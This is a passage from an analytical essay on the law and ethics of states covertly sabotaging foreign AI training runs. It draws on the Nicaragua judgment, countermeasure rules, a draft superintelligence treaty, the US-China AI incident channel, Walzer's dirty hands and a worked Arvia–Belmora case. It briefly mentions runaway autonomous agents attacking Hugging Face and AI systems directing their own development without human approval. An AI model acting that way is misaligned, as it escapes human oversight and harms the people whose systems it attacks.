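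The CIA has said that the United States complies with international law in covert action "to the extent possible". Deeks notes in *The Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers* that the wording was chosen to avoid naming the rules that apply. A foreign government can't tell from it what the agency would refuse to do.

### Reporting self-defence to the Security Council

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and requires it to report any defensive measures to the Security Council immediately. The report is usually a short letter. It comes after the state has acted, so it doesn't spoil surprise, and it need not describe sources or methods. Article 51 requires much less disclosure than Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, under which a state would present its evidence before acting.

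Two attacks on the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz show how a report to the UN Security Council lets other governments dispute a state's justification. American aircraft bombed the plant in June 2025, and within a week the United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence and had meant to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity. Some governments disputed this claim. Nobody ever sent the Council a letter about Stuxnet, which attacked centrifuges at the same plant.

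In Nicaragua v. United States the Court had to decide the legal effect of a missing report. The United States had armed and trained the Contras and, through the CIA, mined Nicaraguan harbours. It claimed to be defending Nicaragua's neighbours, chiefly El Salvador, but it had sent the Council no report. It did not take part in the hearings on the merits. An American reservation kept the Court from applying the Charter as a treaty, so it applied customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding.

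The Court held that reporting is not a condition of lawful self-defence under customary law. But it added that a failure to report may help to show whether the state itself believed it was acting in self-defence. It also recalled that the United States had taken a similar view in the Council when another state failed to report.

The Court rejected the American claim of self-defence by twelve votes to three, mainly because it found no armed attack by Nicaragua that would justify the response, so the missing report did not decide the case. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, dissented and argued that a state can't lose an inherent right by failing to report its use. That seems correct about the right itself, since a state under real attack shouldn't become an aggressor because it forgot to report. But the Court was using the omission as evidence that the United States did not believe it was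 acting in self-defence, and deliberately hiding an operation is stronger evidence of this than forgetting to report it.

A saboteur could reply that it stayed silent only to avoid escalation, which may be true. In that case, it could report once the crisis had eased and explain the delay. The late report would still breach the duty to report immediately, but it would tell other states the saboteur's legal claim. If the saboteur never reports, they are left to infer that it had no claim it was willing to defend.

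The judgment also contains a duty to warn that doesn't depend on whether the operation was justified. By fourteen votes to one, with Schwebel in the majority, the Court found that the United States had broken customary law by failing to disclose the existence and location of the mines, which ships of several countries had struck. Extending this rule from mines to malicious code would be an argument by analogy, and the analogy is strongest for code that can spread to bystanders, as Stuxnet did. Even a state with a good reason to attack one laboratory has no obvious reason not to warn a foreign hospital that the code is in its computers.

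### Notice before countermeasures

Countermeasures would matter most if states had agreed to limit AI and one of them broke the agreement. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001. The injured state must:

1. call on the wrongdoer to stop the breach and repair any harm;
2. notify it of the decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate;
3. keep the measures short of force and proportionate to the injury, and as far as possible choose ones it can reverse;
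4. end them when the wrongdoer complies.

The Commission made an exception for urgent measures needed to preserve a state's rights. Its example was a wrongdoing state that withdraws its money from the injured state's banks as soon as it learns of a planned freeze. Notice would then defeat its own purpose, the same problem that Kant's test raises. But the exception covers only the second step, so even in an urgent case the injured state must already have demanded compliance.

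Suppose a state discovers in the fourth week of a three-month training run that the run breaks a treaty. It can demand that the owner stop, wait a week for an answer and still act with most of the run ahead, so the schedule doesn't make the case urgent. The state could argue that a demand would lead the owner to move the work to a hidden site. This might justify acting without notice, but only if the state had some evidence that such a site existed. Interrupting the run would also fit the rules better than secretly corrupting it, because the owner could resume the run if the accusation proved wrong.

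Several governments have loosened the notice requirement for cyber operations:

- Brian Egan, then legal adviser to the US State Department, said in 2016 that a state must generally make a prior demand, but that what counts as sufficient depends on the circumstances.
- Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in 2018 that Britain did not accept a duty to give notice in every case when it responds to covert cyber intrusion, since the law could not require a state to expose highly sensitive capabilities.
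- France and the Netherlands both said in 2019 that an injured state may dispense with notice when it has to act urgently.
- Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, said in 2020 that there is no absolute duty to notify in advance.

These positions support covert sabotage less than they seem to. They concern notice before the act, so they don't establish that a state may deny the act afterwards. They also assume that the target has already broken the law, and Wright was speaking about responses to hostile intrusions, not attacks on research.

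Secrecy also makes it harder for a countermeasure to serve its purpose, which is to induce the wrongdoer to comply. An owner who blames the failure on his own engineers will start the run again. Sabotage may stop the breach for one run even if the owner doesn't understand why it failed, but it doesn't induce him to comply, and the Commission's rules are written for a wrongdoer who can choose to stop.

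### What secrecy does to the law itself

Customary law develops through what states do and how they justify it. When a state acts and gives a legal reason, others can accept the reason or protest, and over time their responses show what the rule is. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it openly claimed self-defence, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the Charter. When Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, it made no claim, so other governments had no legal argument to reject, and most kept quiet. The response in 1981 made clear what states thought about attacks on unfinished reactors, but the silence in 2007 could mean approval, indifference or caution.

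Perina's *Black Holes and Open Secrets* (2015) argues that this is a general problem with using force covertly. A state that doesn't acknowledge its conduct takes no part in the public debate about it, which distorts the evidence from which others judge what the law is. Perina doesn't assume that covert action is illegal, and thinks states often have legitimate reasons for it. But if a state believes its action was lawful, keeping it secret means losing the chance to strengthen the rule it relied on and leaving third parties to define the law.

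Neither suspected sponsor of Stuxnet, for example, has stated a legal position on the operation, so the best-known assessment is in the *Tallinn Manual* on the law of cyber warfare, published in 2013. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that its international experts agreed the operation was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack. If it was a use of force, the sponsors needed a legal justification, and the public doesn't know what it would have been.

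Perina also gives the strongest reply to her own worry. A covert breach may damage a rule less than an open one, because it creates no precedent that others can cite.

The argument overlooks the Court's 1986 observation that a state confirms a rule when it openly departs from it but appeals to an exception within the rule. The United States did this in a sense with its letter about Natanz, since a government that pleads self-defence concedes that it needs an excuse. An open breach really threatens a rule only when the state claims a new right. A covert breach is therefore better for the law than an openly claimed right to sabotage, but not necessarily better than an acknowledged breach with a conventional excuse, even a poor one.

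Perina herself argues that unacknowledged conduct weakens rules by making people doubt that they bind anyone, and that it may contribute to the rules falling out of use. A single hidden operation is unlikely to do this, but a series of partly open ones could, because every government would come to assume that the others break the rule whenever it suits them.

For AI, the greater harm of secrecy may be that it prevents states from developing a shared rule. Many people would accept that states need some lawful way to stop a project that endangers everyone, and the existing legal categories barely provide one. A government that acted openly would have to identify the project, the danger and the limits on its own conduct. Other states might reject its claim, in which case laboratories would know that the old rule still protected them, or accept it with conditions. If several governments sabotage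 projects in secret, each will follow its own threshold, and no shared one will develop from their practice.

### Protective action under a draft treaty

A treaty is one way to make the rule first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a complete draft. It sets out the agreed halt that Scher and Barnett, two of its four authors, prefer to deterrence by sabotage. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Because these thresholds measure computation rather than danger, they may catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones, but an owner can at least work out where a project falls.

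The coalition would enforce the limits through sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary. The draft calls such disruption protective action, treats military force as a last resort and provides for review to guard against abuse. Its article on protective action also appears to require a public statement with each action, issued at the start or as soon as security permits, stating the purpose, the activities targeted and the conditions for stopping.

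If negotiators kept that requirement, a state could begin an operation in secret but could not deny it forever. This would allow surprise but rule out a policy of making the owner's engineers blame themselves. However, a state could claim for decades that security did not yet permit a statement, so the treaty should set a deadline and let someone other than the acting state decide on extensions.

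A second concern is who would review the evidence. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members. If one of them disabled a project in the other's territory, each would have a reason to examine the evidence closely. But if they acted together against a company in a third country, the two governments that carried out the operation would also review it. The draft's sponsors expect nearly all states to join, and say that a determined coalition could "sufficiently suppress other AI development" elsewhere. Under general treaty law, an agreement can't bind a country without its consent, so the coalition would need a justification from outside the treaty to act against a country that never joined. If it claimed self-defence, Article 51 would oblige it to report, whatever its own rules allowed.

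### What the US–China incident channel could carry

The United States and China have no such treaty, but in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term, while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI incidents". According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly by 17 November who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should follow an alert.

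The clearest use for the planned US-China incident channel would be reporting accidents. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects that an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger for using it. If runaway agents like those that attacked Hugging Face got into a Chinese laboratory, an American official could use the channel to warn Beijing, provided the American government knew about the break-in. Triolo says both countries would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents.

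According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US-China dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also described it as a way to notify the other side of serious incidents involving a government's own models. If one state's agency sabotages the other's model, that doesn't obviously count as such an incident, and there is no misunderstanding to prevent if the attack was deliberate.

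*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh published after the Beijing summit in May, goes further and excludes hostile acts by design. It recommends a voluntary channel for technical facts, run by civilian agencies. In the provisional design, the channel is "not a venue for attribution", and other mechanisms would deal with hostile incidents that one side attributes to the other. The proposal defines an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. This leaves out gradual loss of performance, which is what quiet corruption of a training run would look like.

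These limits make sense because calls on a channel that carried accusations would probably go unanswered just when an accident needed explaining. Beijing did not answer calls on the existing hotline after the American bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999 or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Accusations of sabotage, and the demands that must come before a countermeasure, would therefore have to go through embassies or perhaps through military crisis communications, which the two governments also agreed to speed up, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

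The channel could still help indirectly. A government whose laboratory had suffered an unexplained failure could ask whether the other side knew of a runaway agent or faulty tool that might have caused it. An honest "no" would narrow the possible causes without an accusation. But a saboteur could use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. If that came out, nobody would believe the next genuine warning, so both governments have an interest in a firm rule against using the channel for deception. Refusing to answer would be safer than lying, though the other side would still learn something from the refusal.

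Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a broader arrangement that would also develop shared definitions and review incidents afterwards. A government could use such a review to make a belated admission. The two governments could also use the arrangement to agree in advance on what each should tell the other about a method it considers dangerous, even if it never says how it learned of the method.

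Only the two governments would see what they exchange this way, unless they chose to publish it. Others may learn little, as their meeting in Shenzhen in November shows. Bessent told a television interviewer that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included this. Deeks finds that most of the secret agreements that have come to light since 1945 are consistent with the Charter, and some have reduced the risk of conflict between nuclear powers. A private promise not to sabotage each other's laboratories might do the same, but a third country whose own laboratory was at risk would not know whether the promise left it open to sabotage.

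## Judging an operation that fails the tests but is called necessary

A government whose operation fails every test so far can still claim it had no choice. Suppose its intelligence service concludes that a foreign laboratory will finish, within weeks, an AI system that its makers won't be able to control. The laboratory's government refuses to talk, a public warning would only make the engineers hurry, and no treaty body can act in time. The first government secretly ruins the training run. It admits that it could not have announced its maxim and that nobody independent checked its evidence. But it argues that the tests exist to protect people, and that everyone would have died if it had followed them.

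The nearest precedent is Gabriel Schoenfeld's defence of the Manhattan Project's secrecy, which Mokrosinska (2022) examines in *Necessary but Illegitimate*. The American public knew nothing of the project, and even many of its workers didn't know what they were building. Schoenfeld calls self-preservation "the most fundamental business of democratic governance", and he thinks the survival of American democracy outweighed the loss of democratic control. The comparison gives a saboteur only limited support, because the Manhattan Project was a secret programme to build a decisive weapon. In that respect it resembles the laboratory more than the sabotage, so the laboratory's government could use the same defence.

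### Three verdicts

Someone judging the operation doesn't have to choose between approving and condemning it. The philosopher David Owen separates justification from vindication. An act is justified if the agent could have given the reasons for it in advance. A vindicated act lacked such reasons, but when people look back on it, costs included, they have no reason to regret that it happened. For example, the family's relief might vindicate the neighbour who broke in to disconnect their boiler. Owen stresses that vindication doesn't make an act justified.

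| Verdict | What has to be true | Does it license the next operation? | What officials owe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The state had the right to act, under rules it could defend to the people affected | Yes, under the same rules | An account of what they did, once the need for secrecy has passed |
| Illegitimate but vindicated | The state had no such right, but nobody has reason, all things considered, to wish it had held back | No | Admission, repair and submission to judgement |
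| Wrong | The state had no such right, and people have reason to regret what it did | No | The same, with a heavier penalty |

### Why necessity doesn't give a state authority

Mokrosinska argues that necessity can at most vindicate secrecy and never makes it an exercise of legitimate authority. She restates the argument in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. She reasons that political authority differs from arbitrary power because moral and legal principles limit it. A government that pleads necessity wants to set those principles aside, so it needs a further principle to determine when it may do so.

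The usual justification offered for such an operation is threshold deontology, the view that certain duties hold regardless of the consequences unless keeping them would cause harm above a certain threshold. Mokrosinska objects that officials can keep lowering the threshold. When an unforeseen threat appears, they can decide that meeting it requires a lower threshold, and they can do the same for the next one. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet makes the same point about emergency laws. If a law lists the emergencies that allow a government to suspend it, the government can claim that a new emergency is urgent enough to suspend the list.

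Governments have stretched powers meant for exceptional cases. British ministers could block the release of documents in "exceptional circumstances", and they used this power to withhold Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner observed that if they kept doing so, the most important minutes would always count as exceptional. After the Bataclan attack in Paris in 2015, the French government used its emergency powers to put climate activists under house arrest around a United Nations summit two weeks later. A state with a published danger threshold for AI would be similarly tempted to claim an exception whenever a laboratory below the threshold did something unexpected.

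Mokrosinska, following Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon, argues that officials can't solve the problem by writing a better rule for recognising real emergencies. A rule for exceptional cases would make them unexceptional, and officials would need another rule to know when that one applied, and so on without end. This argument is too strong for emergencies in general, but its conclusion is sound for a government engaged in covert sabotage. Traffic law lets an ambulance pass a red light, and nobody needs an endless series of rules to apply it. But a police officer or a court can disagree with the driver about whether there was an emergency. In covert sabotage, the government that wants the exception also decides whether it applies, and hides the case from anyone who might disagree.

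She still thinks a secret can be legitimate because officials with the proper powers chose it, as long as it respects rights and isn't a deep secret. The Manhattan Project fails that last condition, as does Poland's silence about the CIA prisons on its territory, which also covered up the abuse of prisoners. A sabotage programme with published rules and real oversight might meet these conditions at home, but calling it necessary would not make it more legitimate.

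### Dirty hands and supreme emergency

In *Political Action*, the political theorist Walzer (1973) asks what happens to a good person who does something terrible for a good reason. He imagines a politician, elected to end a colonial war, who must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in buildings. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people inside. Walzer thinks the politician did what he should have done and also committed a crime. He says the politician has dirty hands, and that we know he is a moral man because he doesn't deny it.

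This resembles vindication, but Walzer's politician knows at the time that he ought to act, whereas a vindicated agent has to wait for others to judge the act in hindsight. Walzer also rejects the idea that a good result removes the guilt. The victims might forgive the politician, but later events can't absolve him on their behalf, because those events usually have many causes besides his choice.

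Walzer's early examples of dirty hands include cases far short of catastrophe, such as a candidate who trades school-building contracts for votes. He later narrowed the idea a great deal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* recounts. On his later view, leaders may dirty their hands only in a supreme emergency, when an imminent danger threatens the survival of the community. His main case is Britain's bombing of German cities, which deliberately killed thousands of civilians. He thinks the prospect of a Nazi victory made the bombing necessary until roughly the end of 1941, and that the later raids were immoral.

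Human extinction would be grave enough to qualify, but it's less clear whether most other feared outcomes of a rival's AI project would be. The encyclopedia objects that Walzer fails to distinguish the death of a community's members from the loss of its way of life. People have lived through foreign occupations and adapted, and it isn't obvious that avoiding one would justify slaughter. Sabotaging a computer is much milder, so a lesser danger might justify it. Still, a government should have to say whether it fears extinction, subjugation or the loss of its technological lead, because "catastrophe" can cover all three and the last isn't an emergency of Walzer's kind.

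### The reply that a just act leaves no guilt

Just war theorists reject the idea of doing wrong in order to do right. Darrell Cole, an ethicist at Drew University, applies this view to covert action in the magazine Providence (2018). He follows Augustine and Luther, who held that a soldier with proper authority, a just cause and a right intention can kill with a clear conscience. In his view, a covert operation may break the law and still be morally good, in which case those who took part have nothing to repent.

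Cole condemns the Nixon administration's attempt to start a coup in Chile, partly because he finds little sign that it cared what sort of government Chileans would get. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly supplied Poland's Solidarity movement with printing and communications equipment. Cole concludes that the Americans did no wrong in this case, because the movement was popular, the intelligence was good, the only alternative was open conflict with the Soviet Union, and they chose the least intrusive help.

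Cole's conditions are hard for sabotage to meet. The state must have a realistic chance of success and no better alternative, use the least damaging method, and show its good intention through its actions. A government that ruined a rival's training run and then used the same method at home would fail that last condition. Cole also holds that harm to innocent people may be a foreseen side effect but never the means to success. Clandestine sabotage often works by deceiving engineers into blaming themselves, so their false belief is part of the method. Although deceiving an engineer is far less serious than the brutality Cole has in mind, and some engineers may know that they are building a weapon, the saboteur can't call the deception a side effect.

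If an operation met all the conditions, the officials behind it would not be guilty on Cole's view, but there would still be a case for disclosure. He says that people who use force rightly should be able to give good reasons for it. Officials who believe they acted justly also have less to fear from an inquiry than those who believe they committed a crime, so they have a weaker excuse for denying the operation after the danger has passed.

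### What denial prevents

Walzer says that a politician who was nothing more than a politician would pretend that his hands "were clean". A government that denies its sabotage does the same. It claims permission to dirty its hands but avoids the acknowledgement of wrongdoing that, in Walzer's account, distinguishes a moral leader from an ordinary liar.

A minister might reply that he acknowledges the wrong privately and suffers for it. Walzer discusses such a politician, whom he traces to the sociologist Max Weber, and distrusts him because he decides his own punishment. He may be sincere, but nobody else can tell. Confessing to a committee with security clearance is better, because someone else then knows about the wrong, but the people he harmed still don't.

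Deniability can also spare officials from feeling guilty. Walzer describes firing squads in which some of the rifles hold blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he killed the prisoner. He sees no harm in this if the execution is just. But a soldier who believes the prisoner is innocent can't hold that belief very seriously if he takes part anyway and the trick comforts him. Leaders who arrange not to learn the details of an operation comfort themselves in a similar way.

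Walzer prefers a model from Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian terrorists kill and accept execution for it. He compares them to people who commit civil disobedience, breaking a rule for a good reason and accepting the punishment. He admits that usually nobody is in a position to punish a politician. For covert sabotage, someone would have to arrange the punishment beforehand.

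### What owning up would require

The government would first need a disclosure date, fixed when it approves the operation and controlled by an independent body, as any rule of deferred disclosure requires.

The state would also owe compensation. Robert Nozick suggested that someone who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may still have a duty to make reparations, and we can accept this without agreeing that the person is guilty. Hospitals that lost computing services and engineers who lost their jobs would have the clearest claims. The laboratory's owner would have a good claim if the forecast was wrong, but a poor one if he was breaking a treaty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen de Wijze thinks that all the citizens of a democracy should contribute, including those who opposed the act, perhaps through higher taxes. The encyclopedia questions whether dissenters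 share any guilt, but accepts that they may have a special responsibility to criticise the decision and help repair the damage, which they cannot do if they never hear of the sabotage.

Finally, officials would have to submit to an inquiry that could find against them. Mokrosinska leaves open how a state should express vindication. Courts might use their discretion to excuse officials, or the public might judge them. Harel and Sharon favour tools such as pardons, which mark the act as exceptional without changing the rule. All of these require someone to name the people responsible. Cole's example of reaffirming a rule after breaking it is Winston Churchill's refusal to honour Arthur Harris, who directed the bombing of German cities. This is a poor model for sabotage, because Churchill had approved the bombing himself and let a subordinate bear the disgrace.

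Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels object to punishing people for doing what they had to do. Their objection is a good reason for leniency, but only after an inquiry confirms the emergency. Others will worry that the threat of a penalty would stop officials from preventing a disaster, but an official who expects millions of deaths should be willing to risk his career to prevent them. His willingness shows only that he is sincere, since fanatics would take the same risk.

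### Testing the emergency itself

All of this assumes that there was an emergency, and the person who declares it should not be the person who wants the operation. If necessity alone gave permission, people who aren't officials could act on it too. The encyclopedia notes that Walzer, after some resistance, conceded that groups without a state might also face supreme emergencies. Activists convinced that AI will kill everyone would then be permitted to sabotage laboratories in the country that ordered the operation. A government that would prosecute them, however sincere they were, must be relying on something more than necessity, such as its legal powers and the checks on them, and it should have to show that it respected those checks.

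Officials need evidence of how likely the disaster is, as well as how large it would be. If they just multiply the two, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people counts as 800,000 deaths, and they could defend an operation that killed almost as many. Nobody can measure such a small probability for an unfinished model, and ruining a training run usually delays the danger without removing it. Bjola (2014), in *Secret Diplomacy and the “Dirty Hand” Problem*, proposes four checks before governments negotiate in secret: how likely and how serious the greater evil is, which lines they won't cross, whether open channels could work, and whether the secret method could make matters worse. Sabotage does more harm than secret talks, so it should have to pass at least these checks, and officials should also have to show that secret talks wouldn't work.

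Imminence is harder to judge. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer connects people's unease about preventive war with the thought that they may rightly fight only once somebody threatens them. Defenders of sabotage reply that AI leaves less time to wait, but strategists who want an early attack often say something similar. The government should therefore have to show what it would lose by waiting another month.

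Sabotage is also unusually hard to vindicate, because nobody can examine a model that was never finished. If no catastrophe follows, officials will say they prevented it. An inquiry would need other evidence, such as the laboratory's own records or the behaviour of systems that others later built by the same method. Without such evidence, it should conclude that the operation has not been vindicated.

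An emergency also has to end. Harel and Sharon allow necessary violations only as single acts that set no rule for the future. The laboratory can start another run, so a government may want to sabotage it again, and by the third or fourth operation it has a policy and needs the authority a policy requires. According to the encyclopedia, leaders who plead necessity should also try to change the circumstances that created it. For AI, that would mean using the delay caused by the sabotage to seek limits and inspections. A government that uses the delay to extend its own lead weakens its claim that it had no choice.

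The hardest case comes when both rivals declare an emergency. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether a society's enemies could use the idea too. If each state fears subjugation by the other's AI, each has the same argument for sabotaging the other and for hurrying its own project. An outsider then can't use the plea of necessity to decide which side to support. A fear of losing control is different, because a system that nobody can control endangers its makers as well. A government that gives this reason for sabotaging a rival's training run should stop its own comparable work, or let outsiders check its claim that its own work is safer.

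## A worked judgement: one operation, three degrees of secrecy

Suppose that two invented states, Arvia and Belmora, both have advanced AI laboratories. A Belmoran company is two weeks into a ninety-day training run, and Arvia's intelligence agency fears that the finished system could carry out AI research with nobody approving its work. That might give Belmora a lead that Arvia could never close, or produce something that nobody controls. The agency's evidence is a large purchase of chips, a jump in the data centre's electricity use and the word of one engineer there, who is willing to help ruin the run. The agency puts the chance that the project is as dangerous as it fears at one in five. If the project is not, the company is training an ordinary commercial model.

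Belmora has threatened nobody, and no treaty limits what it may train. The data centre also runs the booking systems of two hospitals. Arvia is a democracy whose leading laboratory is a few months behind on similar work. Its ministers are considering three versions of the operation.

- Deniable: Arvia has never said whether it sabotages foreign projects. The minister approves the plan alone, the agency corrupts the run so that the engineers will blame themselves, and Arvia denies everything if anyone asks.
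- Reviewed: Two years ago Arvia published a rule that it will disable any project in which AI systems direct their own development without human approval. It rules out methods likely to kill, and it neither confirms nor denies single operations. A judge, two legislators (one from the opposition) and two AI specialists with no stake in the industry see all the agency's evidence and can refuse permission. An independent body publishes the file after four years, or sooner if the company discovers the sabotage.
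- Open: Arvia publicly asks Belmora to pause the run and admit inspectors, and offers to open its own laboratory on the same terms. If Belmora still refuses after three weeks, Arvia interrupts the run with a cyberattack that leaves the saved copies of the model intact, and admits it the same day.

### The three versions under the tests

The deniable version is both covert and clandestine, and nobody outside the minister's circle knows whether Arvia applied a danger threshold, or what it was. The maxim fails Kant's test, even with Luban's revision. Because Arvia published no rule, the operation is a deep secret, and the engineers, Belmora's government and Arvia's own voters get no reasons for it.

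Some of the secrecy has a proper purpose. Arvia needs surprise for up to eleven more weeks and may have to protect the engineer for much longer, but refusing to comment would serve both needs almost as well as a false denial. The denial mainly hides a breach of the rule against intervening in other states' affairs. Ministers could still plead necessity, but they asked Belmora for nothing before they acted, and their own laboratory continues to operate. If the company's records later proved the danger real, people might be glad of the sabotage, but nobody is likely to search those records without knowing that the sabotage happened.

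In the reviewed version, the panel has to address a problem that the minister could ignore: Arvia's rule covers only projects that have passed the threshold, and a one-in-five chance does not establish that this one has. The panel should refuse, or send the agency back for better evidence. Arvia could have written a looser rule that permits sabotage on a one-in-five chance if the danger is grave enough. It could announce that rule and still act on it, but if the agency's forecasts were accurate, Arvia would wreck four harmless projects for every dangerous one. Foreign laboratories would have strong grounds to reject the rule, however careful the panel was. The standard of proof matters as much as the threshold, so a government has to publish both to disclose its policy fully.

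If the agency finds better evidence and the panel approves, the operation does well on the domestic tests. Voters know the rule, and people independent of the agency have checked the case. The engineers wait four years to learn that they didn't cause the failure. Belmora has no say at any stage, and the panel can't give Arvia a legal right to intervene there.

In the open version, Arvia gives up surprise. Belmora may move the run to another site during the three weeks, and its leaders may refuse in public what they would have conceded in private. The demand could also start a hunt for the engineer who talked. But Belmora gets a chance to answer. If it shows inspectors that the run is commercial, sabotage is unnecessary, though a refusal would prove little about the run's purpose.

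The open attack is probably still unlawful, because Belmora has committed no breach that would justify a countermeasure. But other governments at least have a claim they can reject.

| Test | Deniable | Reviewed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold | The minister's private belief | Published, but a one-in-five chance doesn't meet it | Stated in the demand |
| Kant's publicity test | Fails | Could pass if the rule demands good proof and binds Arvia too | Survives announcement unless Belmora hides or hurries the project |
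| Second-order publicity | Fails | Passes | Not needed |
| Reasons for those affected | None | Voters know the rule now; engineers learn of the case in four years | Everyone hears them before the attack |
| Operational reasons for secrecy | Justify silence for a time, but not the denial | Justify silence until the file comes out | Arvia gives up surprise and may expose its source |
| Oversight at home | None | Strong, if the panel sees all the evidence | Legislature, courts and press |
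| Duties to other states | Unlawful, with no notice or report | Unlawful, admitted late | Probably unlawful, but others can contest it |
| Plea of necessity | Weak, since Arvia tried nothing else | A later inquiry can check it | Stronger, since Arvia asked first |

### How Arvia could misjudge the project

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives reasons to doubt any figure like the agency's one in five. A foreign agency can most easily track computing power, chips and data centres, but these may be a poor guide to how close a project is to a breakthrough, because new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, with far less money and infrastructure than leading American models needed, and senior officials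 from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

Arnold also expects progress to come in sudden jumps, across many laboratories at once, while governments spread false information about how advanced they are. He imagines American officials preparing to sabotage China's projects because it is stockpiling advanced chips, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud service. Arvia's evidence about chips and electricity would look the same either way. An agency could also miss a new model design until the rival was out of reach. In Arnold's worst case, a state knows its information is poor and attacks because it expects its rival to strike first.

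Hendrycks and Khoja replied a month later in the same magazine, which Hendrycks edits. They accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say the cause is the race for superintelligence, which would lead states to misjudge each other with or without MAIM. They expect inspections and regular talks to reduce these mistakes. That is a fair defence of MAIM as a theory, but Arvia's minister has to decide before any inspections exist. Automated checks that could confirm a project's limits without revealing its code would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues call these speculative. Hendrycks and Khoja also note that, on most projections, AI systems improving themselves would take months or years to reach superintelligence. If so, Arvia has time for a few days of review.

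### The 2002 estimate of Iraqi weapons

American intelligence agencies made a mistake of this kind in October 2002. In a joint assessment for policymakers, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), they stated with high confidence that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. Most of the agencies also believed that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, about 1,500 people searched the country, according to the National Security Archive. They found no substantial chemical stockpiles, no biological ones, and no attempt since 1991 to rebuild the nuclear programme. The WMD Commission, which the president had appointed to explain the failure, concluded in its *Case Study* of Iraq that "these assessments were all wrong."

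The agencies had relied heavily on Iraq's purchases of high-strength aluminium tubes, which most of them thought were for uranium centrifuges. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The WMD Commission found that the analysts had come to demand proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, and had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove. Nearly all their information about mobile biological laboratories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

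Arvia's agency could go wrong in the same way. Once convinced that the project was dangerous, it could treat the company's commercial plans as a cover story and ordinary security as concealment. The engineer who wants to help might have a grudge against her employer.

The analysts had reason to be suspicious, because they had once made the opposite mistake. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected. An agency surprised by DeepSeek might similarly overestimate the next Chinese model. One case can't show how often agencies are wrong, especially a case people remember because the agencies were wrong.

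The episode also shows which kinds of review might have helped. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, finding no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing an integrated nuclear weapons programme. Specialists at the Energy Department concluded that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, yet their department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. Other countries' intelligence services mostly made the same mistake. Inspectors, who could visit the sites, did better. According to the United Nations (2003), Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme.

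But Hans Blix, who led the search for other banned weapons, told the same meeting that verifying Iraq's disarmament would take months even if Iraq cooperated fully. The invasion began twelve days later. Arvia has only eleven weeks before the run finishes.

Published evidence can be exaggerated too. The secret estimate began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), left out "We judge that" and stated the rest as fact. The White House released the secret key judgements in July 2003, four months into the war, and the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the wording the public had not seen.

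Politicians can add their own exaggerations. A 2004 Senate inquiry blamed the agencies for overstating their evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005). Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* describes a later Senate report, which found that some of the administration's inaccurate statements went beyond even what the agencies had concluded. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney* reports that senior Republicans on the committee accused the Democrats of picking evidence to suit a partisan agenda. If Arvia chooses the open version, its public demand should include the agency's figure of one in five and any dissent, since a minister will be tempted to leave out both.

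### What review is worth

The case for the panel can be put in numbers. Let:

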